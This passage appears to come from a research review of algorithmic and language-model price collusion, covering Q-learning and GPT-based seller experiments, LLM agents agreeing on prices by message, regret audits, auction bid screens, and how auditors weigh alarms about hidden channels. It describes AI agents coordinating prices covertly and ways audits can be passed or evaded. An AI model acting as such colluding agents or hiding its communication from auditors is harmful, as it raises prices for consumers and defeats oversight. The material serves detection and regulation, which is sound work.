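Calvano and colleagues ran their experiments with Q-learning, a method much older than language models. The program keeps a table of estimates, one for each price it could charge after each possible pair of prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round the program updates one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · [profit this round + δ · best estimate for the next round],

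where α sets how fast it learns. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, and it experiments less as time goes on. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and had no contact except through prices.

For each combination of settings, the researchers ran 1,000 pairs of sellers until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the combinations. In the combination they studied most closely, the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

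They then tested for punishment. Once a pair had settled, they forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies. The other seller cut its price in response. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases.

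Programs that couldn't sustain a price war earned much less. Without any memory of past prices, they charged close to the competitive price. When the researchers reduced δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for up to 12 of those 16 points. The patient programs with a memory had therefore learned to deter price cuts with short price wars, unlike the permanent one in the earlier example. They earned most of the monopoly profit with public prices as their only link.

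### Prices that come from poor learning

Prices can also stay high because programs misjudge what a lower price would earn. Suppose a program in the same market tries a price of 1.66 only twice, and both times its rival happens to be experimenting with 1.47. It earns about 19.4 each time, well below the 33.75 it gets when both charge 1.92. It may then never try 1.66 again, although 1.66 would have earned it 41.2 against a rival charging 1.92. If both programs make this mistake, prices stay high even though neither would punish the other for cutting its price.

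*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) offers evidence that apparent collusion can come from algorithms exploring too little. When the algorithms explored more thoroughly, behaviour that had looked collusive became more competitive. More sophisticated algorithms might therefore compete harder rather than collude more effectively.

Ignoring the rival can have the same effect. In the market above, a seller that raises its price from 1.47 to 1.57 loses about 21% of its sales if it does so alone, but only about 3% if its rival happens to raise its price at the same time. A program that doesn't track its rival's price may therefore estimate that raising its own price barely reduces sales. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied algorithms that experiment with prices while ignoring competitors. Long-run prices matched the competitive benchmark when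 the experiments gave noisy results, but were higher, and could reach the full monopoly level, when the results were clear.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, question whether the Q-learning results matter in practice. They find that Q-learning can learn collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm. With settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, learning took 850,000 rounds on average, or about 97 years of hourly price changes. Competitors must also commit to the same algorithm and start it at the same moment, with the same settings and list of possible prices, even though the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried outperformed it. They suggest that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise this closely. The firms' managers would make such an agreement by communicating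 before the algorithms started, so an auditor who searched the algorithms' traffic would not find it.

The main reply to the charge of poor learning comes from tests that force one program to cut its price. If its rivals had merely overlooked a profitable price, they would have had no reason to retaliate when the program charged it, and the cut would usually have been profitable. Calvano and colleagues also found that profit gains were higher where punishment was harsher, with a correlation of 0.76 across settings. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, also found that Q-learning programs learn to punish price cuts. The most successful ones used a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, derive conditions under which high prices,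 once learned, persist after experimentation ends.

These replies are convincing about what the programs eventually learned in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, but they don't answer the objection about time and synchronisation. They also don't show that every algorithm that sets high prices has learned to punish. Calvano and colleagues themselves cite an earlier study in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Sellers with no memory and no concern for the future held back even more output than those able to punish each other, which suggests that they held it back because they had failed to learn.

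### High prices without threats or mistakes

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can arise without either poor learning or the threat of a price war. In its model, one seller deploys a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. A second seller then chooses its own pricing method in response. Prices can end up close to the monopoly level, even if the second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to anything.

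For instance, suppose that production costs nothing, customers will pay up to 1, and they all buy from the cheaper seller. Competition would push the price to zero. The second seller charges 1 in 37% of rounds and otherwise draws a price between 0.37 and 1, with lower prices more likely. The learning algorithm earns about 0.37 per customer at any price in that range, because a higher price wins proportionally fewer sales. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just under 1 the best choice, and the algorithm learns to charge it. It then sells only when the second seller charges 1. The second seller gets all the other sales and also averages about 0.37 per customer, so together they earn about 74% of the monopoly profit.

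Neither seller threatens the other or sends a message, and the learning algorithm is making the best reply it can. The second seller has regret because it could have slightly undercut the algorithm in every round, but the algorithm would have learned to respond. A forced price cut would therefore not resolve every case. It can show whether a rival retaliates in the short run, but a seller that doesn't retaliate may still be earning high profits without making a mistake.

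### Language models as sellers

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of them in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each model received up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave written plans for its next turn. It was told to maximise long-run profit, but not how demand worked or that its rival was a computer. The models could not exchange messages.

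The main experiment used GPT-4 with two sets of instructions and 21 runs of each. One set repeated that profit came first, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the first set, sometimes above the monopoly price, and combined profits were close to the monopoly level. In the August 2026 version, Fish and colleagues also report 21 runs of GPT-5.2 with the first set. The figures below are averages over the last 50 rounds.

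| Sellers | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told that lower prices bring more sales | 1.69 | 28.62 | 55% |
| The same, also told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, told that profit comes first | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43% |

Two sellers that both charged 1.79 throughout would have a profit gain of about 89%. GPT-5.2's profit gain was 43%, so its prices must have varied a lot between runs, sellers or rounds. An auditor who looked only at the average price would overestimate how well these sellers coordinated.

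Fish and colleagues looked for signs that fear of a price war kept prices up. Of the 88,419 sentences in GPT-4's plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reset the simulation to earlier rounds, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The seller's prices rose by 0.039 on average. When the replacement sentence was about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038, so erasing the notes can't explain both effects. The written plans therefore influence prices, but each change was only about 5% of the monopoly markup.

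The evidence that the models actually punish price cuts is weaker. When the competitor's price was 10 cents lower, a model's price in the next round was about 1 cent lower under the first set of instructions and about 0.2 cents lower under the second. A seller that undercut a price of 1.92 by 10 cents for one round would gain about 4.3 in profit, and even the stronger response, including its later effects, would cost it only about 1. However, these are average responses to ordinary price movements, and the models might react more strongly to a sudden deep cut.

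*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) objects to inferring punishment from such correlations, because prices also move together when each firm maximises its current profit. The objection matters in this market because a seller doing so would lower its price by about 4 cents after its rival cut its price by 10 cents, a larger reaction than Fish and colleagues measured. The paper also points out that what a model writes need not reflect what drives its actions. Forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would test more directly whether a language model punishes its rival.

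In other experiments, prices depended heavily on the set-up. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model sellers charged about 22% more than the competitive price, while impatient ones priced competitively. The markup was 36% with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 rounds. By contrast, Fish and colleagues' sellers barely changed their prices when told to prefer earlier profit, possibly because an instruction in words influences a model less than a stated discount factor does.

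*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports prices that ranged from nearly the monopoly level to the competitive level, depending on how the researchers deployed the models. The agents that ended up at competitive prices received summaries of past prices and could see their rivals' prices. This is surprising because, in theory, seeing rivals' prices lets sellers punish undercutting. An isolated baseline for language-model sellers therefore has to match the model, its instructions, the number of rivals and the form of the price history.

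### Comparing sellers with and without messages

Language models do use messages to raise prices when they can. In case studies in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sellers of identical goods could talk to each other and were not told to collude. In one simulation, three agents began to follow a leader in raising prices, and in another, the agents agreed at the outset to fix prices. The paper classifies these cases as tacit collusion, but agents that agree on prices by message are colluding explicitly. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models colluded through the communication channels available to them. However, measuring how much communication adds to sellers' profit requires a control group that cannot communicate.

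*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared ten sessions in which sellers could message each other with ten in which they couldn't. Each session had five sellers, who valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers, who valued it at $100. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. In each of 30 rounds they submitted offers, and a trade took place whenever a buyer's bid was at least as high as a seller's asking price. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

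| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
| Sellers' total profit | $450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) | $612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) |

Sellers who could message each other asked higher prices, set increasingly similar prices and showed more intent to coordinate in their reasoning. Their average profit was lower, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. The averages imply about 43 trades out of a possible 150 with messages and about 79 without, so the sellers seem to have lost sales by holding out for high prices. An auditor who looked only at profits would have found no excess profit, even though the sellers were openly coordinating.

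The competitive price that Agrawal and colleagues use, $90, is also only the midpoint of a range. With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 lets every willing pair trade. An average above $90 therefore shows that sellers are getting the larger share of the gains from trade, which they could achieve through hard bargaining alone.

Experiments with people suggest which messages help firms coordinate on high prices, and when. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (2016) compared public price announcements with unrestricted written messages. Written messages led to coordinated high prices in every type of market tested, and their advantage over announcements was larger when the firms differed from each other and when there were more of them. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*,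 Cooper and Kühn (2014) found that the most effective messages were credible threats, made before play, to punish cheating, and that promises to collude also helped. Nobody has established that language models follow the same pattern, and they may need less communication than people if they share training.

### Where excess profit would be evidence

An auditor could most easily infer communication when a few suppliers' agents negotiate confidential contracts, can't see each other's prices, get only noisy sales figures, and expect the competition to end soon. If the auditor knows the suppliers' costs and can show that no agent would have gained by cutting its price, profits above Awaya and Krishna's limit are good evidence of communication. Showing this matters as much as showing secrecy, because poor learning could otherwise explain the profits. The auditor would also have to rule out a public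 index or a customer who tells one supplier what another charged.

Two agents that reprice every hour on a public marketplace see each other's price cuts almost at once and can respond before a cut has earned much, so even a profit gain of 100% would not be evidence of a hidden channel. More sellers, or sellers with different costs, make tacit collusion harder but don't rule it out. Four Q-learning programs still had a profit gain of 56%, and two with unequal costs had a gain of at least 71%.

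In such a market, the auditor can learn more by intervening than by measuring profit. The auditor can close a message route at random while leaving public prices visible. If prices then fall, the messages were helping to keep them high. The auditor can also set one seller's cost at random each round and tell only that seller. A rival that sets its price at the same time can respond to the new cost only if information about it reached the rival by some route other than public prices.

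## Auditing sellers' prices and bids for collusion

A competition authority usually has to work from records of prices, bids and sales, because it can rarely block communication between companies or change a seller's costs at random. Some audits check whether each seller could have earned more by charging a different price. Others look for bidding patterns that competing firms would be unlikely to produce.

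### Measuring a seller's regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit that sellers with pricing algorithms would have to pass. A competing seller charges whatever earns it the most, given its rivals' prices. A seller that keeps passing up extra profit is either bad at setting prices or keeping them high for some other reason.

Suppose a product costs a seller 4 per unit. At a price of 10, the seller sells 50 units and makes a profit of 300. If it could have sold 90 units at a price of 8, it would have made 360, so its regret is 60. As with agents' regret in team tasks, the calculation holds everyone else's actions fixed.

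Over many rounds, the audit uses calibrated regret:

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ_t [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

Here T is the number of rounds, p_t is the price charged in round t, and u_t(p) is the profit a price of p would have earned in that round. The rule σ replaces some prices with others, for example by changing every price of 10 to 8 and leaving the rest unchanged. The same rule applies to every round, so the audit doesn't penalise a seller for failing to predict each round's demand.

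A simpler measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which colluding sellers would pass such a test. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and customers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. Competition would lead to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. Instead, both charge 0.66, except that the first seller can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less and charges them 0.3.

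The first seller earns about 0.178 per customer, slightly more than the 0.177 it would have earned by always charging the best single price. But if it had charged 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, it would have earned about 0.191. Calibrated regret includes this missed profit because it is calculated separately for each price.

### From sales records to a verdict

In every round, the seller records the probability its algorithm assigned to each price, the price it drew, and the resulting sales. The regulator doesn't need the algorithm's source code or the rivals' prices.

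Nobody observes what the seller would have sold at other prices, so the auditor has to estimate it. Suppose the algorithm charges 8 in a randomly chosen 10% of rounds and sells 90 units each time. The auditor divides those sales by the 10% probability to get 900 units, and counts zero units at that price in every other round. The average over all rounds is then 90, which is correct. If the seller rarely tries a price, the estimate for that price is noisy because it depends on a few heavily weighted rounds.

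The regulator then reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. Estimate the calibrated regret for every unit cost the seller might plausibly have.
2. Take the lowest of these estimates, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt about its costs.
3. Add an error margin, which is larger if the seller tried some prices only rarely.
4. Pass the seller if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target level of regret.

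With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with at least the same probability. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

T = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k · p_max/r)² · (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest of them, and π is the smallest probability the algorithm gives to any price.

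This number can be very large. With ten possible prices, the highest being 1, a target regret of 0.05, 95% confidence and every price tried at least 2% of the time, the formula gives about 1.7 billion rounds, or 55 years for a seller that sets a new price every second.

Trying prices at random also costs money. To try each of ten prices at least 2% of the time, the seller can choose at random in a fifth of all rounds, but this could increase its regret by as much as 0.2, four times the target. Trying each price only 0.1% of the time limits the increase to 0.01, but raises the number of rounds needed for the audit to about 660 billion. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real audit might need far fewer rounds. Still, the method is better suited to sellers in busy online markets than to firms that change their prices once a week.

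### Untried prices and unknown costs

Some sellers have ordinary reasons to avoid certain prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) changes the audit so that these sellers can take part. For a price the seller didn't try, the audit uses estimated sales at the nearest lower price the seller did try. If there was no lower price, the audit assumes that everyone would have bought. Both figures are upper limits on sales, because demand doesn't rise when the price goes up.

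In the earlier example, suppose the seller usually charges 8, sometimes charges 10 and never tries 9. The audit assumes that all 90 customers would have paid 9, which would have earned the seller 450. Charging 8 therefore appears to give up 90 per round. But if only 70 customers would have paid 9, the seller would have earned 350, which is less than the 360 it earns by charging 8. The seller can correct the error by occasionally charging 9.

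The refined audit still uses the plausible cost most favorable to the seller, so it can miss high prices. If the seller's unit cost were 5.5 instead of 4, it would earn 225 at either price and have no regret about charging 10. A regulator who considered 5.5 a plausible cost would therefore fail to flag the high price.

Hartline and colleagues tested this with two Q-learning programs, again with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, in 100 runs of a million rounds each. The programs usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, well above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, a regulator who knew the true cost would flag this seller, but one who accepted 0.3 as the cost would not.

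This comparison leaves out the audit's error margin. The programs chose among 19 prices and drew most of them only about once each in 1,900 rounds. Even after a million rounds, the formula gives a margin of about 150, so no seller with such a record could pass. The simulation is good evidence that uncertain costs can hide high prices, but it also shows that the guaranteed version of the test is far from practical.

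Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market. Companies that supply pricing software could also have to record the costs that sellers enter.

### What it means to fail

A seller that fails the audit either kept charging prices it could have improved on or didn't collect enough data to show otherwise. It may have failed because it learned poorly. The Q-learning programs in this simulation had no memory of past prices, so they couldn't have been punishing each other for price cuts. Their prices were high because their profit estimates were inaccurate.

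Tacit collusion can also produce regret. If a seller could have earned more in a round by undercutting its rival, the audit counts the difference as regret, even if the seller held back because it expected a price war.

Neither explanation requires communication, and sellers that do communicate may pass the audit. For example, one hotel might secretly tell another that a large conference is coming. If each then charges its most profitable price given what the other charges, neither has any regret, so the audit can't detect their hidden communication.

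Hartline and colleagues deliberately leave communication out of their audit. They point out that sellers often respond to the same information without colluding, as when hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays. They also want every seller to be able to pass the audit by its own conduct, whatever its rivals do. Since a regulator can't see what a seller believed, it can check whether some plausible cost and some consistent use of information would explain the seller's prices.

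The audit works best when every seller has to pass it. In the example from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the learning algorithm would pass despite its high prices, and only its rival would fail. If no seller has calibrated regret, the sellers' prices form a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices while the others kept theirs.

Auditing best-in-hindsight regret gives weaker protection. Hartline and colleagues prove that one seller can steer a common type of learning algorithm towards high prices that benefit both sellers, without either having this regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) nevertheless lists such an audit as an option for regulators.

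### Mapping how algorithms respond to each other

If a regulator can query the algorithms, it may not need to know the sellers' costs. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) studies pricing programs that have stopped learning. The auditor asks what each program would charge after every possible pair of prices, and draws an arrow from each pair to the pair that would follow. The arrows eventually lead to prices that the sellers keep repeating.

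In a game with three possible prices, two sellers can charge nine pairs of prices. If both always charge the low price, all nine pairs lead straight to the pair of low prices. In two collusive examples, the sellers settle on a higher price, and every other pair leads first to the low prices, as a brief punishment, and then back to the higher price. The auditor can therefore look for a bottleneck, a pair of prices through which many paths pass. Excluding the pair the sellers settle on, the most-used pair lies on one path in the competitive example and on eight in the collusive ones.

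Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested several measures of this kind on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 possible prices. The size of the bottleneck and two related measures correlated with the profit-gain index at between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value, which is promising for a method that needs no data on costs or demand. But an authority would still need to choose a threshold and measure how many competitive pairs it wrongly flagged, because the correlations don't give an error rate.

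The measures also miss sellers that would respond to a price cut by charging low prices forever. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive contained such a threat, which could sustain a higher price as long as no seller cut it. When the measures work, they detect reward-and-punishment strategies, which sellers can follow using only public prices.

### Bids that depend on each other

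Procurement auctions give an auditor more to compare because several firms bid on the same job. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) identifies two properties that competitive bids should have once the auditor has accounted for all public information about the firms' costs.

The first property is conditional independence: once the auditor has accounted for known cost factors, one firm's bid doesn't help predict another's. Two road builders may both bid high on a remote job because their lorries have far to travel. The auditor estimates how distance and other cost factors affect bids, subtracts these effects, and checks whether the remainders are correlated. They may well be correlated if a cartel has chosen a winner and its other members submit fake bids to make the auction look competitive.

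The other is exchangeability, which means that a firm's bid may depend on its rivals' costs but not on who the rivals are. Suppose a firm bids 5% lower when one competitor is based near the job, but doesn't lower its bid when another competitor with the same costs is just as close. Costs don't explain the difference, so the firm may be colluding with the second competitor.

Bajari and Ye applied both tests to 495 contracts for resurfacing roads with oil and crushed rock in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota from 1994 to 1998. Most firms passed, but two pairs, which had one firm in common, failed at least one test. That firm's owner had been to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s, and the authorities had also punished the owner of one of the other two firms.

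Bajari and Ye then asked two industry experts what profit margins were realistic. If either pair had been colluding, the bids would have implied much higher margins than the experts thought plausible, so the analysis found competition by far the most likely explanation. The experts' judgement should be treated with some caution because they ran leading firms in the same industry. Bajari and Ye don't treat the result as proof of competition.

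A careful cartel can pass both tests. If every firm raises its competitive bid by 10%, the bids remain independent and exchangeable. Competing firms with 10% higher costs would submit the same bids, so the auditor faces the same problem as in the regret audit.

Real cartels can also pass without such a precise scheme, so a firm that passes is not necessarily competing. When economists applied a conditional-independence test to bids from a period when a known cartel was operating, the test failed to detect collusion in 89% of pairs of firms.

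The test can also raise false alarms when bidders have something in common that the auditor doesn't observe. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days in auctions for the right to add blocks of transactions to the Ethereum blockchain. If chance were the only source of correlation, a threshold of about 0.025 would control false alarms. But bidders presumed honest were so strongly correlated that a screen with a 5% false-positive rate would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, and more data would not lower that threshold. One reason bids can move together is that a single company may lawfully bid under several names. In this market, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators.

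Bids can also be correlated because agents share a language model. Xu and colleagues had 20 models bid in simulated auctions, each under three prompts. After they removed the effects of the information available to an auditor, bids from agents running on the same model still had an average correlation of 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078), while bids from agents on different models had almost none. Two firms that chose the same model could therefore fail a test of conditional independence without communicating. This correlation can also reduce what the seller receives without changing either bidder's distribution of bids, so audits that examine one bidder at a time, including regret audits, can miss it.

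### Near-tied bidders in Japan

A more convincing screen compares nearly identical firms. *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2022) uses data from about 42,000 auctions for Japanese government construction projects, worth about $40 billion in total.

The government set a secret maximum price for each project. If every bid was above it, officials announced the lowest bid, without naming the bidder, and asked the same firms to bid again, usually about half an hour later. Suppose the maximum is 100 and the two lowest bids are 105.0 and 105.4. The two firms probably have similar costs, and which one bid lower was largely luck, so each should have about an even chance of beating the other in the next round. The second-lowest bidder might have an advantage, because it knows how narrowly it lost, whereas the lowest bidder doesn't know that anyone was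 close.

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2014), an earlier version of the study, gives detailed counts for firms whose first bids differed by at most 1% of the maximum price.

| Firms compared | Auctions | Higher first bidder matched or beat the other in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and second-lowest | 2,160 | 56 (2.6%) |
| Second-lowest and third-lowest | 5,218 | 2,555 (49.0%) |

The lower row is the important control. If firms 1% apart had different costs, the second-lowest bidder should usually have stayed ahead of the third-lowest, but their order was nearly random. Only the lowest bidder had a lasting advantage. The figures include 478 ties in the lower row and 7 in the upper one. Excluding ties changes the shares to about 44% in the lower row and 2% in the upper one, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

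In hundreds of auctions, the firm with the second-lowest bid in the first round lost the second round by a tiny margin, but such firms almost never won by one. Firms that didn't know each other's bids should have narrowly won about as often as they narrowly lost. The natural explanation is that the firms had chosen a winner and the others knew roughly what it would bid.

A firm might also decline to go lower because it had almost no profit left to give up. Kawai and Nakabayashi checked this using auctions that went to a third round, in which the second-lowest firm cut its bid substantially. These firms could have bid lower in the second round, yet they showed the same pattern of narrow losses. About 90 firms that Japanese authorities prosecuted in four cartel cases also showed this pattern.

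In the 2022 version, Kawai and Nakabayashi identify more than 1,000 firms whose conduct was inconsistent with competition. These firms won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of the total. The earlier version tested each firm at the 5% level, which would by chance flag up to about one in twenty competitive firms. The overall pattern is therefore stronger evidence than the result for any single firm.

This is close to the inference from a planted secret, because a firm's sealed bid is private information and the others acted as if they knew it. But it doesn't show that the firms communicated between the two rounds, because they could have agreed on their bids for both rounds before the auction began.

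Firms may also learn to avoid a screen once they know about it. Kawai and Nakabayashi later reported that firms seem to have kept colluding after an intervention that disclosed information, and to have changed their bids to hide the evidence.

### Prices after real sellers adopt software

Data from real markets also suggest that pricing software can reduce competition. Hartline and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, which found that prices rose substantially after both stations in a two-seller market switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite the 2024 published version of the study as linking adoption to higher margins. They also cite work by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) that links shared rent-setting software, including RealPage's products, to higher rents in American apartment buildings during economic recoveries.

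These findings don't establish how the software raises prices. It may have learned to punish price cuts, or it may estimate demand better than a manager did. Stations with no nearby rival are a useful comparison because better estimates could raise their margins too, while punishment could not. Sellers also choose when to adopt the software, and may do so when they expect higher margins anyway. Even a rise that occurs only after both rivals adopt it could come from tacit collusion, poor learning or a supplier that passes information between them.

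### Parallel prices and plus factors

American courts face a similar problem when competitors charge similar prices. As Hartline and colleagues explain, some older decisions, including Supreme Court cases from 1939 and 1946, found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement. More recent decisions require one. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court said tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained in 1988 that courts face a practical difficulty, since they can hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how its competitors will react.

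A court can still infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence. It looks for parallel conduct plus additional facts, called plus factors, that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. These facts work like the controls in an audit, because similar prices alone could come from similar costs or from each firm watching the others. Facts like the narrow losses in Japan could help, since independent bidders would have had little reason to produce them.

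A failed regret audit is weaker evidence of an agreement, because a badly designed algorithm can fail without one. Hartline and colleagues therefore propose the audit as a new legal requirement. The 2025 version compares this requirement to a per se rule, under which a practice is illegal regardless of its effects. Investigating which costs are plausible would be closer to the rule of reason, under which a court examines a practice's purpose and its effects in its market.

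### A shared supplier of pricing software

Competitors that use the same supplier's pricing software may not need to contact each other to coordinate. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential information and align their rents. Hartline and colleagues describe the legal theory as one of covert communication through the algorithm.

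If the allegation is correct, one landlord's private data could affect another's rents even though the landlords never messaged each other. An auditor with access to the software could test this by randomly altering one landlord's confidential figures and checking whether the recommendations to its competitors change. A change would show that the software passes information between landlords. The auditor would still need to find out whether this raises rents, for example by comparing recommendations made with and without competitors' data.

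A supplier could also make rents move together without passing on any private information. If it sells every landlord the same formula and the formula uses only public data, the landlords' prices have a common cause, but there is no hidden channel between them. This can still be illegal because, according to Hartline and colleagues, current US standards prohibit a third party from coordinating sellers on an algorithm known to produce prices above the competitive level.

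### Rules on pricing algorithms

In 2024, San Francisco banned the use of algorithms to set rents. California and New York enacted measures on algorithmic pricing in 2025. The federal Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, introduced in the Senate in January 2025, was still a proposal in July 2026. That month, in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) interpreted the state measures and the federal bill as attempts to suppress even implicit communication between algorithms. They argue that algorithms can't learn to compete well under such a restriction.

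Their argument is a mathematical proof, which they illustrate with a simple game. The environment has two states, and a learning algorithm chooses among three actions with these payoffs:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| State 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The environment is in state 1 for the first half of the game and state 2 for the second half, but the algorithm isn't given this information. Always taking the same action earns at most zero overall. An algorithm with no calibrated regret has to play action 1 throughout the first half because it can't predict the change. In the second half, it has to play action 2 at least half the time. Over 1,000 rounds, it earns at least 250. It does better than any fixed action because its changing choices reflect useful information about the environment.

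Hartline and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen between two algorithms that adapt to each other. Banning all useful information that arises from their interaction could therefore rule out algorithms that would have found competitive prices.

This is a good argument against a very broad ban, but a weaker one against narrower rules. The proof uses specially constructed games in which players get their information from their own payoffs as they play. A rule against giving one seller its competitors' confidential data would not stop an algorithm from learning this way. Hartline and colleagues themselves recommend closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information.

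## Deciding what to do after an alarm, and what alarms miss

When any test raises an alarm, the auditor still has to judge how likely the alarm is to be correct. Suppose an auditor monitors 10,000 pairs of agents, and 10 of the pairs have a hidden channel. The test catches 80% of the pairs with a channel and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 8 pairs that have a channel and about 100 that don't, so only about 7% of the flags are correct.

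A stricter test makes flags much more reliable. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.01% and the test still catches 80% of channels, it raises about one false alarm and 8 true ones, so about 89% of the flags are right. The base rate matters just as much. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs had a channel, about 90% of flags would be right even with the 1% false-positive rate.

### From an alarm to a probability

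Bayes' rule gives the same answers in a form that is easier to update:

odds of a channel after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm | channel) / P(alarm | no channel).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. In the first example, the odds before the alarm are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.01 = 80. The odds afterwards are 80 to 999, a probability of about 7%.

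The denominator of the likelihood ratio has to include every way an innocent pair could raise the alarm, but a p-value accounts only for luck. Suppose a pair's excess has a p-value of one in a million, and one innocent pair in 500 shows the same excess because the test software leaks the answer or because of shared training. The denominator is then about 1/500, the likelihood ratio is 400, and the probability of a channel is 29%. An auditor who used the p-value as the denominator would get a likelihood ratio of 800,000 and conclude that a channel was 99.9% certain. Running more rounds might lower the p-value to one in a billion, but the probability would stay at 29%. To raise it, the auditor has to rule out leaks and shared training.

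A second test can do more than a larger first one. Suppose the auditor gives every flagged pair in the first example a planted-secret test that catches 80% of channels and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent pairs. A pair that also triggers this second alarm has about a 98% chance of having a channel. A pair that doesn't trigger it still has a 1.6% chance, which is 16 times the base rate, so it isn't fully cleared. The auditor can multiply the two likelihood ratios only if the tests' errors have unrelated causes. If the same faulty software runs both tests, the second alarm adds little evidence.

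An auditor rarely knows the base rate of hidden channels, so trying several values is safer. With a likelihood ratio of 8,000, the probability that a pair of agents has a channel is 89% if the base rate is one pair in 1,000, and 44% if it is one in 10,000.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A 7% chance of a channel is too low to justify accusing anyone but high enough to justify looking further. Let C be the cost of a response if there is no channel, and B the net benefit of the response if there is one. The response is worthwhile when the probability of a channel is above

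C / (B + C).

The table applies this to five responses. The costs and benefits are invented, in arbitrary units, and each response is compared with doing nothing.

| Response | Harm if there is no channel | Harm of holding back if there is one | C and B | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More logging | Storage costs and staff time | Evidence disappears | 1 and 99 | 1% |
| Planted-secret test | Computing costs and a short delay | The auditor can't tell a channel from an innocent cause | 4 and 96 | 4% |
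| Isolation | Agents lose permitted help and work more slowly | Information keeps flowing | 15 and 85 | 15% |
| Suspension | Useful work stops | The agents can keep causing damage | 100 and 100 | 50% |
| Accusation | An innocent developer or firm loses business and reputation | Whoever is responsible faces no consequences | 1,900 and 100 | 95% |

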